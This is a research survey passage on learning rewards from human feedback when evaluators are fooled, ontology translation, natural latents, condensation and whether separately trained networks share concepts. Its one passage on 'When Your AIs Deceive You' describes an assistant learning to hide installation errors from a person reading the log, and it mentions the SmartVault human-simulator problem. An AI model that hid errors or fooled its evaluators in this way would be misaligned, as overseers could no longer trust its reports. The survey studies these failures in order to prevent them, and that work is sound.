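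A belief model is complete if it leaves no ambiguity that matters. Theorem 2.11 concerns when this happens. If the person's weights can be any numbers, the feedback determines every true value exactly when each λ(ξ) is a weighted sum of the beliefs ε(o) that the observations produce. The example does not meet this condition, because its beliefs are all (1, 0) and no weighted sum of them gives (0, 1).

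The beliefs can meet this condition without being true. One clip that makes the person believe (0, 1) is enough to determine b, even if that belief is wrong and other clips still fool them. An uncertain belief can be just as useful. If a blurry clip leads to the belief (0.6, 0.4) and a score of 6, then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4b = 6, so b = 0. The program therefore learns more from people who are unsure whether they are seeing a grasp than from people who are confidently wrong every time.

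OpenAI fixed the original problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which corrected people's beliefs by helping them judge depth. With an accurate model of what people believed, only a few clips would have needed the lines. Lang and Forré make a similar point with a code vulnerability that the evaluator does not detect. The evaluator's feedback does not determine how valuable it is to avoid the vulnerability, but one additional observation can.

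Lang and Forré's approach grew out of a less flexible one. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) represented a person's beliefs as probabilities over complete sequences of world states. In their main example, an AI assistant installs software while a person reads the log, and the assistant can hide error messages. If the person trusts a clean log too much, ordinary training on their choices teaches the assistant to hide errors, which the paper calls deceptive inflation. If the person is too suspicious of missing detail, the assistant may learn to fill the log with detail they would rather not read, which the paper calls overjustification. Lang and colleagues prove that when training on such feedback yields a policy worse than the best one, that policy has at least one of these faults.

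Lang and colleagues then gave a program the exact beliefs of a simulated person in four small cases. The ordinary method chose a bad policy in all four, while this program found the best policy in three. They acknowledge that one of the three successes was luck, because the feedback still fitted more than one set of values. The program failed in the fourth case for the same reason. A successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed errors, so the feedback revealed only an average of the two outcomes' values. If the person thinks the two outcomes are equally likely and the average is 5, the values could be 5 and 5, or −90 and 100.

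Lang and colleagues noted that people do not form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment. They suggested modelling people's expectations about the features that affect reward, as λ and ε do.

### When the designer uses different features

Lang and Forré's more important results drop the assumption that the designer knows which features the person uses. Let λ_D describe events, and ε_D the person's beliefs, in terms of the designer's own features. This model covers the person's if, for any values the person might have, some weights R_D on the designer's features give the same true values and the same scores as the person's model. According to Theorem 3.2, a designer whose model is complete and covers the person's can infer the right value for every course of events from the feedback, without knowing the person's features.

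Theorem 3.5 gives a way to meet the covering condition. It requires a linear ontology translation, which is a linear map Ψ from the designer's features to the person's that is correct for both events and beliefs:

Ψλ_D(ξ) = λ(ξ) for every ξ, and Ψε_D(o) = ε(o) for every o.

If such a map exists, the weights R_D = ΨᵀR do what covering requires, because

R_D · λ_D(ξ) = R · Ψλ_D(ξ) = R · λ(ξ),

and the same steps work for beliefs.

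Suppose the designer distinguishes a pinch from a palm grip, and uses three features: "pinched", "held in the palm" and "in front". The person just thinks "grasped". The map Ψ adds the two grips together:

Ψ(p, q, f) = (p + q, f).

The person's weights of (10, 0) become (10, 10, 0) on the designer's features. Several descriptions of the person's mistaken belief are acceptable.

| Designer's description of the belief, when the hand is really in front | Translation by Ψ | Correct? |
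|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0): a grasp of either kind | (1, 0) | yes |
| (1, 0, 0): a pinch | (1, 0) | yes |
| (0, 0, 1): what really happened | (0, 1) | no |

The designer can safely be wrong about which grip the person imagines, because the person's values do not depend on the grip. But using the facts in place of the person's beliefs, as in the last row, would attach a score of 10 to "in front", which is the original mistake.

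Covering the person's ontology is not enough without completeness. If the designer always described a believed grasp as (0.5, 0.5, 0), the feedback would determine only the average value of the two grips. The weights (40, −20, 0) would fit as well as (10, 10, 0), and an agent trained on them would not pick up a ball that it could hold only in its palm. Finer features therefore make it easier to cover the person's ontology but harder to learn the right weights. Extra detail in the imagined beliefs can help. If the designer described some believed grasps as pinches and others as palm grips, their equal scores would show that both grips are worth 10.

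### What may be loose

These theorems relax the coupling. Somebody trying to build the SmartVault's direct translator has to find the translation and check it. The theorems require Ψ to exist, but nobody has to know it, because the program fits R_D to the feedback directly. The two sets of features can differ in name and number, and the person can be wrong about what happened.

The information requirement from the first section still applies. The designer's features must distinguish a grasp from a hover, so they cannot come only from the camera the person watches. In a simulator, a program could read the robot hand's true position, but in a real laboratory it would need another way to measure it.

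The one exception is when the designer already knows that "in front" has no value to the person. A model with only the feature "grasped" can then cover the person's values, although it cannot translate the whole ontology. Correct prior knowledge of what people care about can thus replace some of the translation.

The designer's main new requirement is a good account of what each observation leads the person to believe, expressed in the same features that describe what happened. This account is in effect a human simulator, which was unwelcome as a reporter on the SmartVault. Here it is useful because it explains people's scores, while a separate function describes the events.

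### Building the model from a foundation model

Writing ε_D by hand would be hopeless for most tasks. Lang and Forré propose to take both ε_D and λ_D from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses. The network's internal features as it processes a full record of events would supply λ_D. To get ε_D, developers would make the network imitate the person's beliefs about an observation, for example by prompting or finetuning it, and read the same features again. They would then fit weights that predict the person's scores from ε_D, and apply those weights to λ_D to reward the agent.

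The proposal relies on foundation models representing human concepts in a form that a linear map can extract. Whether they do depends partly on whether separately trained networks share features. The proposal also relies on the imitation changing those features. If the network changed only its words, ε_D would still describe the facts rather than the human's beliefs.

Lang and Forré did not test the proposal experimentally, but other work bears on parts of it. According to *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), linear probes can extract what a character in a story believes from a language model's activations, and steering along the probe's direction changes the model's answers about false beliefs. The activations therefore contain some of the information needed for ε_D. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that these representations improve with model size but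 can change with irrelevant details of the prompt. The model's representation of what is true in the story is much more stable. This suggests that λ_D may be easier to obtain than ε_D.

A separate feature for "the person believes the ball is grasped" would not be enough either. If the program learned that this feature is worth 10, it would reward the person's belief rather than the grasp itself. It has to assign the 10 to "grasped", so someone must convert the belief back into the features that describe events.

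Having the model adopt the person's point of view would avoid that conversion. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested something close to this in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They had language models play 15 historical characters, including Darwin, and used probes to measure whether the models internally represented statements as true. Some statements were claims the character would have believed but that are now known to be false, such as that light travels through an invisible aether.

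The models stayed in character well, and Llama 3.3 70B gave answers that fitted the character's identity every time with only a prompt. But its internal representation changed little. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, finetuning on a character's answers raised the character's false beliefs by only 0.05. Open Character Training, a stronger method that trains on a written description of the character's outlook and on self-descriptions in that character, raised them by 0.124.

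This result counts against the simplest version of the proposal. A model asked to think like the fooled evaluator might write "the ball is grasped" while its features still represented a hand in front of the ball. Those features would belong in the last row of the grip table. However, the models distinguished falsehoods the character would have believed from other falsehoods on the same topics, which suggests that a more sensitive method might recover some of what the character believes.

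*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger changes. The researchers found a direction in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 27B that separated correct from incorrect answers. They then replayed a conversation about whether a model is conscious, and another in which a model describes the power of chakras and finally calls itself a god. For questions related to each conversation, the direction reversed, so that incorrect answers looked factual. General science questions were mostly unaffected. A science fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect than a conversation the model seemed to be part of.

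The two papers used different models, statements and ways of inducing a role, so they do not directly contradict each other. Lampinen and colleagues' finding gives some reason to hope that a long enough conversation could make a model's features follow another point of view. But it also casts doubt on Ψ, which has to be one fixed map. If a direction means "true" at the start of a conversation and "false" at the end, no fixed linear map that relies on it alone can be right both times. The developers would have to build Ψ from features that keep their meaning, or control the context in which they read the features.

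### Errors in the model of beliefs

Even without such reversals, no belief model will be exact. Lang and colleagues proved in 2024 that, when the ambiguity is zero, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause proportionally small errors in the inferred values. But the constant of proportionality can be large if the person's beliefs are nearly the same for every observation.

In this version of the robot hand example, the program already knows that a = 10, and the true value of b is 0. In both cases below, the assumed belief is wrong by 0.01 for each feature.

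| Assumed belief | Actual belief | Score | Inferred b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.40) | (0.59, 0.41) | 5.9 | −0.25 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.02) | 9.8 | −10 |

Both models are complete, but the second has little practical use. Showing people some clips that they interpret very differently would be better than collecting thousands of scores for clips that they all take to be grasps.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) traces errors back one step further, to a learned model of how the world changes. If a program calculates beliefs from that model, the model's mistakes affect the beliefs, then the features of each course of events, and finally the inferred reward. The paper bounds the total error across these steps.

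A belief model can also leave out relevant beliefs, such as what the person believes about the agent's abilities. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who trusts the car's driving might prefer a clip of the short road, while someone who doesn't might prefer the long one, even if both know exactly what happened in each clip and want the same thing. In a study with human participants, Dandekar and colleagues changed people's preferences significantly by changing what they believed about the agent. A program that modelled only beliefs about the events in the clip could wrongly infer that someone who distrusts the car's driving likes longer journeys.

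Linearity is a further assumption. One way it can fail is that people's values may not be weighted sums of the features. Suppose a grasp needs contact from both the thumb and the finger, and contact from either alone is worthless. If the only features are "thumb touches" and "finger touches", each must have a weight of 0, so the weighted sum is also 0 when both touch.

The designer can add a third feature, "both touch", and give it a weight of 10, but the person's beliefs about the first two features do not determine their belief about the third. A person who gives each contact a probability of 0.5 might think that the two contacts always occur together, which makes the expected value 5, or that they never do, which makes it 0. The belief model therefore has to represent how the person thinks the features are related.

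People's scores may also not be linear in their beliefs. A cautious person who is 60% sure of a grasp might give the clip 3 points instead of 6. The program would solve 0.6 × 10 + 0.4b = 3 and get b = −7.5, wrongly recording the person's caution as a dislike of hands in front of balls. This error happens to discourage hovering, but a person who scored generously when in doubt would push b above zero and encourage it.

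Finally, training the agent changes which events occur. *Mathematical developments in abstract information theory and safe reward learning*, Lang's doctoral thesis, proves that a learned reward with low error on its training data can still lead to a much worse policy than the best available, because optimising the policy causes a distribution shift. A belief model fitted to ordinary clips may correctly predict how people interpret a hand hovering in front of a ball, but not how they would interpret a trick the agent has not tried yet. Designers who keep collecting feedback as the agent improves have to keep checking what people believe they are seeing.

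## Natural latents and condensation: when translation is guaranteed

Lang and Forré's method requires a translation between the designer's features and the person's. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, explained in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) why there may not be one. People care about things like trees, friends and the happiness of strangers, which they infer from what they see and hear. Their values therefore depend on latent variables in their own world models. They also want more than a reassuring estimate of those variables. For example, someone whose friend disappeared ten years ago may want the friend to actually be happy, even if they never learn the truth.

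Some of these variables may not correspond to anything in a better model. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that adopts the person's model will make poor predictions about a world without ghosts. If the AI keeps its own model, "the ghosts are happy" may have no meaning in that model.

Satisfying the person's estimates instead brings back the SmartVault problem. An AI that asks people to rank possible worlds from pictures might learn that they prefer massacres that stay out of the news. Calling this a mistake assumes that the idea of a massacre refers to something in the world that the pictures left out. Wentworth therefore asks which variables in one model correspond to variables in another, and what "correspond" means. Trees are a hopeful case because examining one tree gives information about others, and an alien with a very different model of the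 world could notice that too.

### Two models with the same predictions

Two models can make exactly the same testable predictions and have completely different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from this problem, popularised by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in *Natural Latents*. For example, one model of a sealed container of gas might have a variable for temperature, while another has no such variable and instead predicts the right end from a record of every molecule at the left end. Both could predict equally well.

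Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who hold probabilities and update them on evidence. Alice can stand for the overseer and Bob for the AI system. Their models agree on the probability of every combination of values of two observable variables, X₁ and X₂, but may disagree about everything else. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable l, and Bob with a latent variable s. Alice wants to be sure that a translation t(s) = l exists, whichever s Bob uses.

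Two properties decide this. A latent variable *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if it accounts for everything they have in common. In symbols, s mediates if

P(x₁, x₂ | s) = P(x₁ | s) × P(x₂ | s).

Wentworth and Lorell require this of both agents' latents, since a good model should explain why its observables are related. The second property is *redundancy*. A latent variable is redundant if each observable is enough to work it out alone, so that

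l = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂)

for some functions g₁ and g₂. A latent variable with both properties is a natural latent.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to being a natural latent over two small regions of the gas that are some distance apart. Measuring either region gives a very precise temperature, so temperature is nearly redundant. Once someone knows the temperature, knowing the molecules in one region tells them almost nothing more about the molecules in the other, so temperature also mediates.

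*Natural Latents: The Concepts* describes a simpler case. One artist draws random green and purple lines, then sends a second artist a copy of only the green lines. The second artist adds new random purple lines. Anyone can read the green lines off either picture, and the two sets of purple lines are independent.

### Why a translation has to exist

Any mediator determines any redundant variable (Wentworth and Lorell, Theorem 1). Suppose s is a mediator and l is redundant, so that l = g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂). Given any fixed value of s, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so g₁(X₁) and g₂(X₂) are independent too. Since both equal l, and independent variables can always be equal only if they are constant, s determines l.

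Let p be the probability that l has some particular value, given s. The probability that both functions return that value is p, since they always agree. It is also p × p, since they are independent. So p = p², which means p is 0 or 1. Each value of s therefore allows only one value of l, so the translation exists.

By Theorem 2, if l mediates, Alice has her guarantee exactly when l is a natural latent. The "if" part follows from Theorem 1. For the "only if" part, suppose Bob uses X₁ as his latent. This is allowed because X₁ cannot vary with X₂ once X₁ is fixed, so X₁ trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so X₁ must determine l. Bob could also have used X₂, so X₁ and X₂ must each determine l, which is the redundancy condition.

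Neither argument uses the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates. To recover a single concept from the agent's model, an overseer needs the concept to be redundant and the agent's latent to mediate. If Alice's latent l also mediates, and so is natural, every other redundant concept over the same observables is a function of l, so l captures everything that is guaranteed to translate. If Bob's latent is natural too, the two latents determine each other.

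De Blanc looks for the map that best matches two models, both available for inspection. Alice, by contrast, can check redundancy using only her own model, before Bob's exists. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists could use the same check to see which of their concepts will survive a change of theory. The new theory would have to make the same predictions about the two observables and explain how they are related.

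### Two batches of coin flips

Real concepts are rarely exactly redundant, so the theorems allow for error. They measure it with entropy, H, the average uncertainty about a variable in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. If X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about l, and s falls short of perfect mediation by ε_med bits, then

H(l | s) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The two batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates perfectly and ε_med is 0. The first batch's majority is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority unless the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which has a probability of about 6%. On average, the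 second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority.

The theorem therefore guarantees that anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the bound is loose but still useful.

The majority is a poor mediator, however. The two batches share about 3.9 bits of information, most of which the majority leaves out. Finer summaries capture more of what the batches share but are harder to recover from the second batch:

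| Summary of the first batch | Uncertainty about it, given only the second batch | Information the batches still share, given the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Which side came up more often | 0.06 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Share of heads, to the nearest of ten equal bands | 0.44 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Exact number of heads | 6.1 bits | 0 bits |

An overseer can therefore make a concept easier to recover by making it coarser. The table also suggests that good natural latents are harder to find than the informal examples imply. Wentworth and Lorell describe the bias of a die as an approximate natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, because both batches give similar estimates of it. But the estimates still differ, and this difference adds to the entropy in the theorem.

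### Testing an overseer's concepts

According to Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, researchers hope to use such results to identify the concepts inside an AI system, inspect the system using those concepts, and perhaps redirect its search towards what its users value. The page estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on this full-time.

Whether the theorems help depends on the concepts an overseer uses. The following table applies the redundancy test to four of them:

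| Overseer's concept | X₁ and X₂ | Does each one determine the concept? |
|---|---|---|
| The room is at 20°C | air at opposite ends of the room | almost exactly |
| The guest is a minor | passport; birth certificate | yes, barring forgery |
| The diamond is in the vault | camera footage; guard's report | usually, but not after a well-hidden theft |
| The patient consented | signed form; patient's account a month later | often not |

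Age passes the test, but this would not help the party robot, because the guarantee covers only agents that predict both documents and can explain why they agree. The robot sees neither document.

The diamond shows a weakness in measuring error by entropy, which averages over all cases, when an overseer often cares most about the rare ones. Suppose thieves take the diamond in 2% of cases, and the footage and the guard's report each miss half the thefts. Each source then leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty, which looks like a small error. The theorem limits the uncertainty left by a perfectly mediating model to twice that, or 0.16 bits. But someone who knows only the theft rate starts with just 0.14 bits of uncertainty, so the theorem guarantees no improvement over knowing that rate.

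Consent does worse, because neither the signed form nor the patient's later account settles whether the patient consented. A patient may sign under pressure or without understanding the risks, and may later regret an operation they consented to or be glad of one they didn't. If every patient signs and one in ten does so under pressure, the form removes none of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty about consent. A hospital's AI system could remember each form, use it to predict the later account as well as the overseer can, and still have no variable from which anyone could work out who consented.

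The theorem gives no guarantee for this pair of observables, but an AI system trained on court cases and medical ethics may well have the concept anyway. The guarantee might hold for a full recording of the conversation with the doctor and the patient's diary from that day, if both reliably showed what the patient understood and wanted.

Researchers have done little to test concepts of this kind. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) criticises the standard examples, such as gases, dogs, teacups and biased coins, and proposes adding monogamy and consciousness. One commenter suggests honesty and asks whether a person who sets an ant trap is being dishonest. The ants carry home poison that they take for food, but most people wouldn't call this a lie, perhaps because they don't regard ants as agents they communicate with. Another commenter replies that "honest" already contains a judgement that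 the behaviour is good. If so, a complete record of what happened would not determine whether someone was honest unless it also showed whose standards to apply. "Consented" may have the same problem, because people disagree about how much pressure makes consent invalid.

### Condensation

A natural latent is one summary that all the observables share, but data often have several layers of shared structure. Suppose four sentences are about one topic, with the first two by one speaker and the last two by another. The topic may be redundant across all four, but it doesn't mediate between them, because sentences by the same speaker still resemble each other given the topic. Adding the speakers' identities to the latent would fix this but break redundancy, since the first speaker's sentences don't reveal who the second speaker is.

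Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, covers such cases. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook that has any of the relevant tags. The aim is to keep the total text in the fetched notebooks small, whatever the visitor asks. Material that several answers share should therefore go into one notebook, with nothing else in it.

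In the mathematical version, the questions are given variables X₁ to Xₙ, and the notebooks are latent variables. Each latent Y_S has a label S, the set of given variables that it helps to reconstruct. The latents whose labels include i must together determine Xᵢ. For a question about a set A of given variables, the *conditioned score* is

χ(A) = the sum of H(Y_S | every Y_T whose label T contains S and more), over all S that overlap A.

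The entropy H is conditioned on the more general notebooks because the clerk always has them to hand when reading a specific one. The score is never lower than H(X_A), the entropy of the answers themselves. If the score equals H(X_A) for every A, the condensation is perfect.

*Elementary Condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example with three words. A fair coin flip determines whether the topic is animals or tools. Each word is then "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools, with equal probability. The three words contain four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word within it. The table compares three ways of storing these bits.

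| | Word 1 | Words 2 and 3 | Words 1 and 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the answer | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Score: each word stored separately | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Score: topic shared by all three words | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Score: topic shared by words 2 and 3 only | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Only the version with a topic shared by all three words is perfect. The last version also has a topic variable, but that variable is mislabeled, so word 1 needs a second copy of the topic.

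Eisenstat's Theorem 5.15 shows how any two perfect condensations of the same variables correspond. For each label S, the latent labeled S and all latents whose labels contain S form a collection, and each model's collection determines the other's. The two models may still divide the information differently between levels. In the three-word example, every perfect condensation must have a top latent equivalent to the topic.

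Theorem 6.8 covers imperfect condensations, where information about one concept may have leaked into its neighbours. Recovering a concept from the other model may therefore require a slightly larger group of latents. The theorem bounds the remaining uncertainty, and the bound depends on how far the latents are from the independence that a perfect condensation requires.

Natural latents are a special case. Give a natural latent Λ a label that covers all the variables, and store each Xᵢ separately under its own label. The score for a set A is then

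H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ) = H(Λ) + H(X_A | Λ) = H(X_A, Λ) = H(X_A), summing over the variables in A.

The first step uses mediation, and the last uses redundancy. The score equals the entropy for every A, so the condensation is perfect, and Theorem 5.15 then implies that two natural latents over the same variables determine each other. A perfect condensation also requires a form of redundancy, because each latent must be recoverable from any one of the variables in its label. Condensation therefore doesn't solve the hospital problem for a concept like consent.

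Condensation also has an algorithmic version, which replaces probabilities with strings of text and suits a particular set of data. Gillen's *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a picture of two red squares on a black background. A good set of strings would have one for "red square", one for each square, and one that combines these into the full picture.

This version works poorly on a random list of bits in which 70% are ones. Each bit carries only 0.88 bits of information, but storing it separately takes a whole bit, so knowing the 70% figure saves no space. Demski's *Condensation and Relevance* (2026) suggests counting likely symbols as shorter, and Gillen reports that Eisenstat had a similar idea. Either approach would let a program benefit from the concept of a biased coin without grouping flips together.

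### Data without natural concepts

Natural latents often don't exist. An exact one requires X₁ and X₂ to satisfy a strict constraint, g₁(X₁) = g₂(X₂), and to be independent given that shared value. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* (2026), which is sympathetic to the theory, calls these requirements stringent. A reviewer of *Natural Latents The Math* points out that many differences between men and women are only statistical, so nobody could discover them by meeting one man and one woman.

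Larger samples can address the reviewer's point. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large batches, and two large groups of people would give nearly the same answer about which sex is taller on average. But this guarantees translation only for the concept of an average difference. A judgement about one person, such as whether this patient consented, can't be based on a thousand similar observations.

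Demski notes that condensation has gaps too, because some data have no good condensation, even approximately. One example is two fair coins and a light that is on when they match. Storing all three separately takes three bits to describe two bits of information. Storing only the coins takes two bits, but the clerk must then read both to answer a one-bit question about the light. Any two of the three variables are independent, so no concept can be recovered separately from each of two variables, and every way of storing them makes the clerk read more bits than necessary for at least one question.

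Wentworth's reply is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that most human concepts are low-dimensional summaries of the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away, and that many kinds of mind converge on roughly the same summaries. Wentworth argues that something like this must be true fairly often for science to work as it does. Wentworth and Lorell add a reason to expect convergence. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, so a system with limited capacity to pass information between its parts benefits from using it. This argument is good for concepts like trees and temperature, but weaker for concepts that people developed to settle disputes with each other, not mainly to predict the physical world.

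Eisenstat has since been working on looser conditions. One requires only that a concept be recoverable from a large enough share of the variables it helps to explain. This suits a concept like a die's bias, which shows up over many rolls. In some cases the translation is also looser. For example, two models of a random walk might record the walker's position at different moments and then fill in the gaps. No entry in one model has an exact counterpart in the other, but a few entries in one can largely determine an entry in the other.

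### Agreeing on what to observe

Both theories assume that the two agents already share some variables and divide them up in the same way. A different division can change which quantities are redundant. Suppose that X₁ is the position of every molecule in an ideal gas and X₂ is the speed of every molecule. Temperature can be determined from the speeds but not from the positions, so it is no longer redundant, even though the gas and its temperature are the same. As Demski puts it, dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them.

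Kirchner tested random 12-token windows of text from the open web, and no method found concepts that saved more than about 0.1 bits compared with storing each token separately. Web text has topics and grammar, but they aren't tied to fixed positions in a random window. Dividing the text into phrases or clauses might have given a different result.

The requirement to agree on predictions is also a problem for oversight, because people want capable AI systems partly for predictions better than their own. In the carbon-14 example, the old model ruled out readings that the new one predicted, so the theorem would not apply.

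Wentworth and Lorell answer that the agents need to agree only about some observables. An overseer and an AI system may have very different expectations about nuclear physics and still agree about the temperature at both ends of a room. Demski points out that the given variables in condensation don't have to be directly observable, and that the agents must agree that these variables exist but not on every question about them. These replies work well for everyday physical concepts but are less helpful in the SmartVault, where the dangerous plans are those whose effects the owner cannot predict.

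A latent variable is natural only relative to an environment, which raises a further difficulty for language models. *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically* notes that these models are trained mostly on text written by people, with little direct data from the physical world. A concept that is redundant across two regions of a gas may not be redundant across two passages of text about gases.

### Finding the concept

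Even when a translation is guaranteed to exist, it may be hard to find. The theorems don't limit how complicated t can be, so finding it may be as hard as finding a translation from raw camera frames. Condensation also ignores how much computation is needed, since the clerks at Demski's information desk can follow any instructions instantly. In the SmartVault, a natural latent would guarantee that a direct translator is possible, but training could still produce a human simulator.

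Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents must still work out which words refer to which latents. They are somewhat encouraged by babies, who learn words from a handful of examples and so must have narrowed down the possible meanings beforehand. Natural latents could narrow them down similarly. In the earlier example of a predictor with 1,000 internal states, 2¹⁰⁰ dictionaries fitted all the labels. If researchers could show that the predictor's natural latent over two suitable observables had just two values, and that "diamond there" was the same latent, only two dictionaries would be possible, and one correct label would be enough to choose between them.

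Even the correct match may not be what the person cares about. Suppose someone believes that a ghost causes both the noises in the attic and the disappearance of nuts from the kitchen, and that either sign is enough to tell when the ghost is active. An AI with a better model attributes both to squirrels. The theorem guarantees a translation, in which "the ghost is active" becomes "squirrels are in the attic". This translation preserves all the person's predictions about noises and nuts, but someone who wants the ghost to be happy might not care whether the squirrels are. Natural latents therefore give a good answer to Wentworth's question about what "correspond" could mean for prediction, but they don't settle what it should mean for values.

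Kirchner has begun to look for such concepts in trained networks. In a small language model trained on the three-word data, a linear probe recovered the topic perfectly. The network had no label for the topic, so Kirchner assigned one by checking which words the topic carried information about, and this gave the perfect condensation.

Kirchner then compared the scores of concepts from sparse autoencoders with those from principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and with those of random directions. In artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder got 86% of the way to the ideal score. It also did best on the openings of children's stories. But principal component analysis did best when the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared first. The autoencoder's top features each picked out a single word and were on about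 2% of the time, so each carried at most 0.14 bits. Features that were on about 20% of the time could carry up to 0.72 bits.

These scores show which methods suit which data, but they don't test the prediction from Eisenstat's theorems that different good representations contain the same concepts. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their best concepts match.

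## Do separately trained networks form the same concepts?

Kirchner's proposed test would compare two small autoencoders. Other researchers have compared whole networks trained separately, sometimes on different kinds of data, such as images and text. They cannot compare the networks' vectors entry by entry, because one network may have learned a rotated copy of the other's latent space. Instead, they often compare which inputs each network places close together.

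*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it likens to Plato's ideal reality behind appearances. A photograph and its caption depend on the same event, so networks that learn enough from either should end up with similar structure. Huh and colleagues expect larger networks to agree more, partly because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

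One study measured agreement between two networks by finding each input's ten nearest neighbours in each network's latent space. The score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common, averaged over all inputs. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more of 19 classification tasks were also more alike. The study also compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1.

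A score of 0.16 means the two lists share 1.6 of their ten neighbours on average. Random lists would share about 0.1 neighbours, so the agreement is greater than chance, but most of the neighbours still differ. Huh and colleagues left open whether this mismatch was noise or a major difference between the networks.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" proves that certain learners converge in an idealised world, but the proof assumes that every kind of observation captures each event completely. Captions leave out most of what a photograph shows, and it is hard to see how a photograph could convey a belief in free speech.

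### Coarse and fine agreement

Some of the reported convergence came from the way researchers calculated the scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identified two biases. With some measures, networks with longer vectors get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

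Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that they no longer matched the images, and recalculating the score many times. If τ is a score that shuffled data would exceed only 5% of the time, the corrected score is

(s − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if s is below τ. The correction greatly weakened the trend for centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, near and far. The correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

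Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, and if the collection contains only one other car, that car may be the nearest neighbour in both networks because nothing else is closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore added millions of images and captions. With more cars in the collection, the nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose for a vision model and a caption about the same make for a language model.

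The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items doesn't by itself explain the fall. When Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow to 1% of the collection, agreement between images and text stayed stable.

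They also found that the original trend did not continue in recent language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on two tests of language prediction and common sense. Longer captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap.

Koepke and colleagues report less clear results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into classes. They state that the gap between vision and language models is largest for the finest structure. But relative to the agreement between two vision models, vision and language models matched about as closely on fine distinctions within a class as on coarse ones between classes. For distances between images of the same class, the correlation between vision and language models was 77–85% of that between two vision models. For distances between class averages,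 it was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 reached by the least similar pair of vision models. The larger collections are therefore better evidence that vision and language models agree only coarsely. Networks trained on the same kind of data agree on much finer distinctions.

*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proposes describing what two models share by all the criteria under which they count as aligned. This would suit an overseer better than a single score, because the overseer could include a criterion for the distinction its reward depends on.

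### Translating without paired examples

If two networks share enough structure, a program might translate between their representations without seeing any input that both have encoded. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for text embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. Their method, vec2vec, takes one model's vector for a text and estimates the vector another model would give the same text.

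An adapter first moves the vector into a shared latent space. A network used for both models processes it there, and a second adapter moves the result into the other model's space. The training data are a million vectors from each model, computed from different texts. Training pushes the program towards four goals:

- Another network, trained to spot translations, cannot distinguish them from the target model's real vectors. A similar test applies in the shared space.
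- A vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model returns nearly unchanged.
- A vector that goes to the other model and back also returns nearly unchanged.
- Translation preserves how similar the vectors for any two texts are.

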